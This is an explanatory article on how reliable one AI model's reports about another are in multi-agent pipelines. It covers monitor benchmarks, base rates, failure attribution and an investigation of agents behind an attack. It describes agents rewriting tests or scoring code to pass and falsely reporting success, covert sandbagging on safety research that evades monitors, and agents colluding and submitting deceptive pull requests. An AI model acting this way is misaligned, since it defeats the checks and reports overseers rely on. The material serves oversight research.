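# Relying on one AI model's claims about another in multi-agent pipelines

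## What a relayed claim about a model is

A multi-agent pipeline is software in which several AI models share one task. One model splits the task into parts, others carry them out, and the models pass results along in written messages. When one model judges another's work, much of its evidence is therefore text that a third model wrote. A relayed claim is a statement about one model's behaviour that reaches the model or person who acts on it through at least one other model. This deliberately broad definition covers both a reviewer's charge that a coding agent tampered with a test and a simple notice, passed along by a coordinator, that an agent has finished its job.

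### Agents, orchestrators and transcripts

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" for a model that can act through the software around it (the "scaffolding"). The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a command or open a file. The scaffolding executes the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and writes its next message, and this repeats until the task ends.

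In many pipelines, an orchestrator agent breaks up the task, hands the pieces to sub-agents and combines their results. Reid and colleagues note that the sub-agents generally cannot see the whole task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system in which a lead agent plans the research, starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, and compiles an answer from their findings. The pattern is now common in programming. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison listed seven coding tools with documentation for sub-agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

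Many messages in such a system are about the world rather than any model. In a fictional case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and a procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000. Reid and colleagues say that LLM agents tend to accept a peer's flawed output as a valid premise for their own work. Agents also tend to accept messages about what another agent did, but the receiver can, at least in principle, check these, because an agent's behaviour usually leaves a record.

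That record is the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, lists a transcript's contents as the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. A system message with the agent's role comes first, followed by a message with the task. The agent's messages then alternate with tool outputs, and each agent message can contain any or all of hidden reasoning, visible commentary, and a tool call.

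Even a transcript can differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The agent's sentences in a transcript are claims like any others, and the transcript's value as evidence comes mostly from the tool calls and their outputs. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how such records work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly caution against treating the reasoning text a model emits as an observation of the computation that produced its answer.

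### A tampered test

In this fictional case, a subscription company runs a pipeline of four agents, A to D. Agent A, a coding agent, has to repair the function that calculates refunds. A customer who pays $30 for a 30-day month and cancels after 10 days should get $20 back. The company has a test that runs the function and compares its answer with this expected value. A's new function counts one day too many and returns $21, so the test fails. At message 212 of its transcript, A changes the expected value in the test from 20 to 21, and the test passes. In its final message, A says that it has fixed the refund function and that all 48 tests pass.

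Reviewer B reads A's transcript of 300 messages and about 12,000 words, and writes: "At message 212 A changed the expected refund in a test from 20 to 21, after the test had failed. The task did not call for this. The new value looks wrong, but I have not seen the refund policy." Summariser C, which has B's report but not the transcript, condenses the report to one line: "A altered a test so that it would pass." Orchestrator D receives that line along with A's final message, and must decide whether to accept the code, send it back, ask someone to open the transcript, or take A off the job.

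The company runs 1,000 tasks a month through this pipeline, and in 50 of them A edits a test it should have left alone. D does not have that figure.

| Agent | Role | What it has seen | What it passes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, coding agent | Subject: the model whose behaviour the claim is about | The task, the code, its own work | The code and a final message |
| B, reviewer | Reporter: the model that first states the claim | A's transcript | A report of three sentences |
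| C, summariser | Relay: a model that passes the claim on without having seen the behaviour | B's report | One line |
| D, orchestrator | Receiver: the model or person that acts on the claim | C's line and A's final message | A decision |

An agent's role depends on the claim. If a fifth agent checks whether B read the transcript properly, B is the subject of what that agent writes. B's report would also count as a relayed claim if D read it directly, without C, because D would still be learning about A's behaviour through B.

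D might have A's transcript, B's report, or C's line. With the transcript, D can go to message 212, look at the edit and the tool's response to it, reread the task, and search for whatever B left out. B's report is testimony. It contains what B thought mattered, B's doubt about the refund policy, and a message number to follow up, but D can't learn from it what B overlooked. C's line is testimony about testimony. It omits the two values and B's doubt, and it adds a purpose ("so that it would pass") where B had only given a sequence of events. C's guess about the purpose happens to be right, but D can't tell that it was a guess, or that it was C's.

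### When an agent reports on itself

A's final message is also a report, with A as both subject and reporter. D receives it directly from A. D then writes to an engineer at the company that the refund function works and all 48 tests pass. The engineer is now the receiver, D is a relay, and A's account of its own work has become a relayed claim. The engineer could easily think D had checked it.

In some widely used tools, one agent relays another's claims to the user by default. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the manual for building applications on Claude agents, a sub-agent's tool calls and results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message returns to the parent agent. The parent may then summarise that message in its own response. A developer who wants the user to see the sub-agent's exact words has to add an instruction saying so.

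A claim can be unreliable before it is relayed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) uses "unfaithful reporting" to mean false or unsupported claims by an agent about its own actions and results. It describes agents that report finished work or working features that their records do not establish, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing checks. A's message is of this kind, although all 48 tests do pass. The study also warns that a wrong assumption can spread into later steps or another agent's work, and that an agent resuming a long job in a fresh context depends on records from earlier sessions. The receiver may therefore be the same model a day later, without the old transcript in its context.

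Self-reports can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so a receiver that discounts only good news can still be misled. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system whose worker agents end each attempt with a status such as "done" or "blocked", and classifies their faults by comparing the reported status with the true state of the work. These faults include false completion, but also false blocking, where a worker reports an obstacle that isn't stopping it, and false infeasibility, where it declares a feasible objective impossible.

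### Four questions about one claim

Asking whether D can "trust" C's line combines four questions that can have different answers. Accuracy is whether the claim matches what A did. Fidelity is whether the claim that arrives is the one B made, with the same certainty and scope. Provenance is the record of who made the claim, on what evidence, and who relayed it. Permission is what D may do with the claim. Small changes to the refund case can make each of these fail while the other three hold.

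*Accuracy.* A makes its edit in a scratch copy of the test and deletes the copy before handing over the code. B misses the deletion and reports that the delivered code contains an altered test. C forwards B's report word for word, with B's name and the message number attached. D then asks a person to open the transcript, which is the only action the company allows on such reports. The person finds the original test in place, so the only error in the pipeline was B's reading.

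*Fidelity.* Here A did alter the test, but the tool's response to the edit is missing from the transcript, so B writes that A "probably" made the change. C passes the claim to D with B's name and the message number but drops "probably". D refers the case to a person, as the rules provide. The line D received is true, but it is more certain than what B wrote. If C drops every "probably", some of the lines D receives will be false but stated just as confidently.

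*Provenance.* C passes on B's exact words, which are correct, but removes B's name, and the pipeline keeps no copy of B's report. D again asks only to see the transcript. D cannot tell whether the words came from a reviewer who had read the transcript, from A's own messages, or from C. Restoring B's name and adding a message number would help somewhat, but Wang and colleagues rank links that an agent declares for itself, such as a citation it generated, as the weakest kind of provenance, because the cited item may not support the claim.

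*Use.* This time the claim is accurate, it arrives intact, and D can trace it to B and to message 212. The company allows B's reports to be used only as flags, meaning requests that someone examine a case. D takes A off all refund work anyway. This is a misuse of the report even though A did tamper with the test, because the company made its rule knowing that B is sometimes wrong, and D would have acted the same way on a mistaken report. In the Rust translation system, workers' self-reports also can't settle a matter by themselves. A status of "done" leads to a check against correctness criteria, and a claim of infeasibility always leads to escalation.

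In practice the answers affect each other. Accuracy is hard to check when nobody can find the source, and B's usual accuracy should affect what the company lets D do with B's reports. But one answer can't substitute for another. A mistake by B is still a mistake when it is relayed word for word with a name and message number attached, and the exact wording and labels may well make it look more convincing.

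### Why pipelines use such claims at all

D could avoid most of these difficulties by reading A's transcript itself. The main obstacle is length. The UK AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models working on 71 cybersecurity tasks. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long and many exceeded 10,000 words, so its staff read a sample by hand and used keyword searches and another language model to look for particular features in a subset. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had a far larger record for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It held about 1,300 transcripts from the agents behind an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, often with many millions of tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even the fictional company's 1,000 tasks a month produce 12 million words, which would take a person 800 hours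 to read at 250 words a minute.

A model reads faster than that, but reading long transcripts can still hurt an orchestrator's performance. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the Codex manual, warns that test logs and command output can bury useful information in the main conversation, and that a model's performance degrades as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. It advises having sub-agents return summaries instead of raw output. Anthropic makes a similar case for its research system, where sub-agents exist partly to condense their findings for the lead agent. Anthropic also reports that multi-agent systems already use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. If every receiver reread every transcript, the system would lose much of the efficiency that justifies dividing the work.

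Some receivers have no access to the transcript, such as an orchestrator that gets only a sub-agent's final message. Privacy can also keep people from reading transcripts. For example, Anthropic's engineers monitor their research agents' decision patterns and interactions but not the contents of individual conversations.

These barriers depend partly on how the pipeline is designed. Codex lets a user open and inspect each agent's thread, and Anthropic suggests that sub-agents save some of their output to files and pass the lead agent a reference. Neither arrangement eliminates relayed claims, because somebody still has to decide which threads and files are worth opening. With 1,000 tasks a month, D will base that decision on lines like C's.

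## How accurately one model reports what another did

C's line depends on B having read A's transcript correctly, and B might misread the edit at message 212 or overlook an instruction that allowed it. To measure how often a reporter errs, researchers need transcripts for which people have established what the agent did. This requires people to do much of the reading that the reporter is supposed to save them.

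### METR's test of monitors

In October 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a collection of this kind called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR built it to test its monitors, which are language models prompted to do reviewer B's job of reading an agent's transcript and looking for bad behaviour.

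MALT mostly covers reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend, and A's edit to the refund test is an example. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. METR searched its existing runs for odd scores and telltale words, checked the candidates by hand, and found 103 runs in which a model had hacked the reward without being prompted to. It also found 32 in which a model gave up with ample resources left, and a few dozen with other behaviour of interest.

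METR found almost no natural sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to underperform or sabotage its tasks without getting caught, and collected 1,505 such runs. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have made these runs obvious to any monitor. METR therefore had another model edit out those mentions. It applied the same editing step to the reasoning from all the other runs so that monitors could not identify the bad runs by signs of editing.

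Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 runs by hand. These were all the runs labeled bad, plus 1,014 that the reviewers confirmed as innocent. The other 8,229 runs are presumed innocent, but METR estimates that 6% of them, or nearly 500, are mislabeled. METR's accuracy figures use only the reviewed runs.

Each monitor received a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk as a reminder of the task. It returned a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. A score counts as a report of bad behaviour if it is at or above a chosen threshold, such as 7. The detection rate (or true-positive rate) is the share of bad runs that the monitor reports, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs it reports. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

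AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, with OpenAI's GPT-5 scoring highest.

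METR judged that its staff could follow up false alarms from about 5% of innocent runs during an evaluation. At that false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. These are good results for a single prompt that METR did not tune. There were about a hundred reward hacks to find, so sampling error alone gives the 87% figure a margin of six or seven percentage points either way.

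Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent tasked with making code run faster tampered with the clock that measured the speed. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0. Its stated reason was that the agent had made valid optimisations without manipulating the scoring script or the timers. This explanation is worse than none, because it would lead an orchestrator to treat the timers as checked and sound.

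MALT also leaves most of what a reporter writes ungraded. METR compared the scores with the labels, but a report like B's also contains a message number, two values and a remark about what the task called for, any of which can be wrong even if the report is right overall. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic detectors on synthetic arithmetic and chemistry tasks, found outputs that were correct under the detector's rule but incomplete or misleading as descriptions of the transcript. In the refund pipeline, a detector that reports every edit to a test file would be correct about an agent whose task was to update the tests, but its report would still mislead D.

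### What the test may overstate

METR's main warning is that a model prompted to sabotage a task often does it obviously, while a model acting unprompted could be more careful. The natural examples have a similar weakness, since METR could only include reward hacks it had found. Both problems would make the monitors look better on MALT than in use. METR saw some sign of this in its evaluation of GPT-5, where the monitors failed to flag a few obvious reward hacks that staff found by other means.

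The monitors also had an easier task than they would have in practice. METR's headline figures measure how well they separated one kind of bad run from benign runs, and exclude runs with other labels. A model reporting on real runs also has to recognize when another model is merely giving up early or hard-coding an answer as a shortcut, and say which it is doing.

A transcript may contain no evidence of sandbagging. METR notes that a careful sandbagger could look just like a weaker model, so detecting it would require comparing its performance across many tasks. Hiding the model's reasoning from monitors made them noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, but made little difference for reward hacking, which has to appear in the code. A monitor for sandbagging therefore depends heavily on the model's reasoning being both recorded and candid.

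A natural case has since turned up at OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of how its GPT-6 Astra model, when doing safety and alignment work, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In a test with otherwise matched tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research, compared with 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. In most of the original sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

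Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks the model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly. Under either explanation, the model's reasoning gave the monitors little evidence. The problem may be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

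### A rerun with newer models

Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system for solving a programming problem. It discovered that it shared a software library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function to pass everything. Hall and Thompson also found trickier cases that the models missed.

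Compared with METR's 87% and 78%, these figures suggest that a year of progress made models much better at detecting reward hacking but very little better at detecting sandbagging. That would make sense if the transcripts contain too little evidence of sandbagging, since a more capable model can't find evidence that isn't there. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies may not have used exactly the same runs, and part of MALT has been public since October 2025, so newer models could have been trained on some of it.

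Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals. Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate counts this kind of failure. If B refuses to read a transcript full of suspicious behaviour and the pipeline records only that B raised no concern, D will treat the refusal as an all-clear.

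The harder Hall and Thompson tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible option where it is very important to catch nearly everything, but they think the models are much better for estimating how common a behaviour is. Simple arithmetic explains their worry about false alarms, though the detection rates alone don't show it.

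### How often a report is right

Suppose 1% of runs are bad, and a monitor catches 80% of the bad runs with a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are bad and 9,900 are good. The monitor correctly reports 80 of the bad runs and wrongly reports 495 of the good ones, so only 80 of its 575 reports, or 13.9%, are correct. Anyone who treats such a report as established will be wrong about six times out of seven.

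The monitor hasn't malfunctioned here. Innocent runs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number. The share of runs that are bad to begin with is called the base rate, and the same monitor yields very different reports as it changes:

| Base rate | True reports per 10,000 runs | False reports per 10,000 runs | Share of reports that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
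| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 45.7% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

The share of a monitor's sandbagging reports that are correct depends on how common sandbagging is, and a test set can hide this. On the reviewed part of MALT, with 1,505 prompted sandbagging runs and 1,014 innocent ones, a monitor with METR's figures would be right in about 96% of its sandbagging reports because METR had supplied so many bad runs. METR warns that the frequency of labels for bad behaviours in MALT is not a meaningful measure of how common those behaviours are.

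The likelihood ratio measures how much a monitor's report changes the odds that a run is bad, whatever the base rate. It is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so a report is 16 times as likely if the run is bad as if it is innocent. Multiplying the odds before a report by this ratio gives the odds after it. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before a report and 16 to 99 after it. Of every 115 reports, 16 are true, which is again 13.9%.

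In the refund company, A-type tampering is more common, affecting 50 of 1,000 tasks a month. If B has the same two rates, it reports 40 of those 50 tasks and also 47 or 48 of the other 950. A report from B raises the odds of tampering from 1:19 to 16:19, so it is right 45.7% of the time. A rule that removes every reported agent from the job would therefore remove slightly more innocent agents than guilty ones. D can't work this out because it doesn't know how many tasks involve tampering. It could learn B's likelihood ratio from a test like METR's, but not the base rate.

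The lack of a report from B is also useful evidence. About 912 tasks a month get no report, and 10 of them contain a tampered test, so an unreported task has a 1.1% chance of containing one, down from 5%. However, the 10 cases that B misses still go through every month.

At a base rate of 1%, reducing the monitor's false positives improves the accuracy of its reports more than catching more bad runs does. If the monitor caught every bad run with no change in its false-positive rate, the share of its reports that are right would rise only from 13.9% to 16.8%. If detection stayed at 80% and the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 1%, the share would rise to 44.7%. Near-complete detection of reward hacking at a 5% false-positive rate, as in Hall and Thompson's rerun, is therefore of little help to someone who has to decide about one reported run.

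All of this assumes that the two rates stay the same across batches of work, and they may not. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system that judges each action separately and flags a run if it finds one malicious action or three suspicious ones. The three-suspicions rule added eight correct detections and one false alarm on one set of runs, but two correct detections and five false alarms on another. A reviewer that a company measured on last year's code might therefore do much worse on this year's.

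The same system caught every attack in two simulated multi-agent settings and raised no false alarms on 20 benign runs. But a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 5% would also raise none in 20 benign runs about 36% of the time, so 20 runs are too few to distinguish it from a much better monitor.

### Reading the Hugging Face transcripts

The task in MALT is to give a verdict on one run, but investigators usually want an account of who did what, in what order, and why. The fullest published description of models producing such accounts comes from Wijk and colleagues' inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The investigators were two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 transcripts, and a dump of the message board the agents had used.

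The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed large nested trees of sub-agents, so a finding could pass through several models before a person saw it. According to Hall and Thompson, the work used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. They say OpenAI also had to raise the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and then to 400 million.

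The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators tried to spot-check this output, but individual messages and pieces of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The agents' reports were also hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators say they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

The investigators caught several errors by agents, some of them late. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some real examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

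The missed data and the invented differences call for different checks. A person can catch an invented difference by opening the transcripts behind it. When data is missing, there is nothing to open, and the figure looks complete. Even a careful search can miss what is there. In a related episode, the investigators searched their first batch of about 285 transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack. They found the writers of three messages. OpenAI searched the same batch in more detail and found the writers of six.

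GPT-5.6 Sol also made errors because it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious pull request (a proposed change to a code repository) with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was plainly malicious and deceptive, and the investigators call the write-up substantially misleading. A reader who checks such an account event by event can miss the problem, because the events may all be true even when the account mischaracterizes them. The investigators worry that the anecdotes in their own report may be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

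The same thing could easily happen to B. A's transcript contains A's commentary, so if A describes the edit at message 212 as "correcting an outdated expected value", B might report a correction. People are susceptible too. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They point out that an agent submitting code for human review includes its own explanation, and that the reviewer tends to accept the stated intent.

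One remedy would be to show the reporter the subject's actions first and the subject's explanation later, or never. METR's results suggest that this would only slightly weaken detection of reward hacking, although METR had few reward hacks with visible reasoning to compare. It would weaken detection of sandbagging more, since the monitors did worse there without the reasoning.

The investigators also had to consider whether their analysis agents were lying. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved, and it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. The investigators thought that reading these transcripts might even make collusion more salient to the agents doing the analysis. They noticed no specific lie, but they are not confident that they would have detected one. Their searches for deception in the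 transcripts relied on the same model, so those searches could not settle the matter. (Altered or missing records were a separate difficulty.)

They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful, better calibrated reports. But they did not have enough time, and they say an investigation of comparable scope would have been "completely infeasible" without the agents. A rough calculation supports this. Even if each transcript held only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300.

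This is a good argument for using the agents, but it doesn't make any particular claim of theirs more accurate. The investigators seem to agree, since they say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones. They did not count how many of the agents' claims were wrong, and could hardly have done so without reading everything. So there is no detection rate or false-positive rate for this kind of work. METR's figures from MALT can't be used instead, because classifying one run is much simpler than reconstructing what over a thousand agents did.

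### Whether models go easy on their own kind

OpenAI models often read transcripts from their own model family. *The Quiet Bundling*, a study from the same newsletter as Hall and Thompson's, reports that coding agents overwhelmingly choose themselves as judge when they write software that calls AI models. If models favour their own family, many reviewers will be lenient towards the agents they review most often. The 2026 evidence on this favouritism is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compare.

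*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge how well service agents handled customer complaints. After adjusting for each judge's use of the scale, it found that every judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family. All four effects were statistically significant, with GPT-5's the weakest. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) found no such preference in a panel of small models, each of which scored its own family's output the same as or slightly below that of the others. Small models may differ from large ones here, perhaps because they are less able to recognise familiar work.

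A model may also prefer its own family's work because that work is better. If a strong model produces better answers and judges well, it will rate its own answers highly, and so will other judges. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, designed an experiment to separate deserved preference from bias. They had ten models choose 20 story ingredients at a time from a list of 200 fixed sentences, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

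Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, each placing at least 81% of its ratings on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the apparent favouritism disappeared, with an advantage of only 0.003 points remaining on the average score. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

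Labels had a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections with the first label about 0.4 points higher on average than those with the second, regardless of who had made them. The first label raised scores relative to unlabeled selections, and the second lowered them. A reporter might therefore judge work too harshly when it believes another model did it, which would lead to more false positives in a search for misconduct.

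These experiments concern taste and quality, which are different from catching misconduct. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the latter in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions, such as code changes and the handling of confidential emails, and varied where the action appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a fresh conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn or in the same response as the rating, so the model was judging what it had apparently just done.

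The model rated actions more favourably when they appeared in its own conversation, and most favourably when it had actually produced them. For code correctness, AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 when the model rated its code in a later turn and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Ratings rose more for incorrect code than for correct code, so they became a less reliable way to distinguish the two. In one setting, a monitor became five times more likely to approve a code change made by following a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Extra reasoning did not consistently help.

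Simply telling a model that it had written the action had very little effect in these tests, whereas Chae and colleagues found that a label alone had an effect. The most likely explanation is that models are more open to suggestion when they judge whether a story outline is original than when they judge whether code works, but neither experiment tests this.

The choice that matters for the refund company is whether to ask A to check its own work at the end of its conversation or to give A's transcript to B in a new one. Khullar and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the first option. They are much weaker evidence against using the same model for A and B, as long as B starts a new conversation and receives the transcript as material to review. The results also matter for testing B, because a test on stored examples written by other models, where the bias is weak or absent, can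 make a self-reviewing agent look much more reliable than it will be.

MALT also provides inconclusive evidence on whether models favor others from the same family. All its prompted sandbagging came from a Claude model, and METR's Claude-based monitors performed rather poorly. METR suspects that its single untuned prompt suited them badly. It saw no difference in how well monitors detected sandbagging when it told them which model had produced a transcript. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether one company's model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

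## How accurately models say which agent caused a failure

Suppose D accepts A's code, and the company starts paying $21 refunds when it owes $20. An engineer asks what went wrong, and B answers that A's edit to the test caused the overpayments. The engineer can easily confirm that A made the edit by opening message 212. But whether the edit caused the overpayments depends on what would have happened if A had left the test alone, which isn't in any transcript.

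### The decisive error

Researchers use "failure attribution" for the task of naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that much later work follows. Let τ be the sequence of states and actions in a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace the mistake with a correct action, keep all earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later steps so that they follow correctly. Call the resulting run τ(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if

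Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0,

which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

The earliest decisive error is not always the worst behaviour in the run. A counted one day too many when it wrote the refund function, and later changed the failing test. Correcting either step would have made the run succeed, because if A had responded honestly to the failing test, it would have repaired the function. The miscount came first, so it is the decisive error under this definition, even though the tampering was worse behaviour.

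The definition refers to a corrected run, but the models that apply it usually don't produce one. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) state that their judge, a language model that names an agent and a step, only estimates a correction's effect by reasoning over the log. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite an earlier study of agent failures, MAST, which found that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run is weak evidence about why that run failed.

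### From Who&When to the 2026 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours choosing one agent and one step to blame in each log, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their choices. GPT-4o then judged the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake.

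GPT-4o was best at naming the agent that caused a failure when it read the whole log, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It was best at naming the step when it read the log step by step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%. Random guessing would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o was hardly better than chance at finding the step.

Newer models do much better. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) gave the same logs to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. By reading the whole log, it named the right agent in 65.8% of cases and the right step in 28.3%. Their method, CoLFA, raised these figures to 69.6% and 46.2%. It works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur, and gives the judge a detailed view of the steps it finds. It also links each agent's work to its assignment, so the judge can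 check whether the instruction was wrong or the agent carried it out badly. However, the judge can choose only among the selected steps. As with MALT, the logs may also have been in newer models' training data.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the Who&When logs omit too much, because they contain what each agent wrote but not the full instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues think this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, including each agent's full inputs and the software needed to repeat the runs. A judge that could search the full records named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, it scored 54% and 17%. D has even less information, since it sees only C's line and A's final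 message.

Chen and colleagues also let the judge rerun the system from suspected steps, which raised its scores to 66.7% and 33.3%. The judge named the correct step in six more of the 220 runs.

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder in long runs. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and CoLFA's best step accuracy was 23.6%. Counting answers within five steps of the right one as correct raised this to only 36.2%.

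| Benchmark | Judge | Did the judge have the task's correct answer? | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, best prompt for each column | In half the trials | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues | Judge that can rerun the system | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
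| LongRCA, Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Some published scores are far higher, but they come from runs in which researchers planted the error. The method in *RecordRoute* (2026), which was trained on labelled failures, found the exact step in 88.5% of cases on one such benchmark, Who&When Pro, but in 27.1% of cases on TraceElephant's natural failures.

Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that planted errors can inflate judges' scores. In one part of Who&When Pro, the procedure for planting an error left no reasoning in the steps after it, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the later steps also contained plausible reasoning. GPT-4.1, without this fine-tuning, lost about four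 points from a starting score of 58.8%. A company choosing a judge should therefore test it on natural failures, preferably from its own pipeline.

### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

The agent that caused a failure is easier to identify than the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. In the hand-built system in Who&When, a random guess names the right agent 12% of the time and the right step 4% of the time. A judge can also guess from the agents' roles. In TraceElephant, about half the failures came from agents that browsed the web, handled files or edited code.

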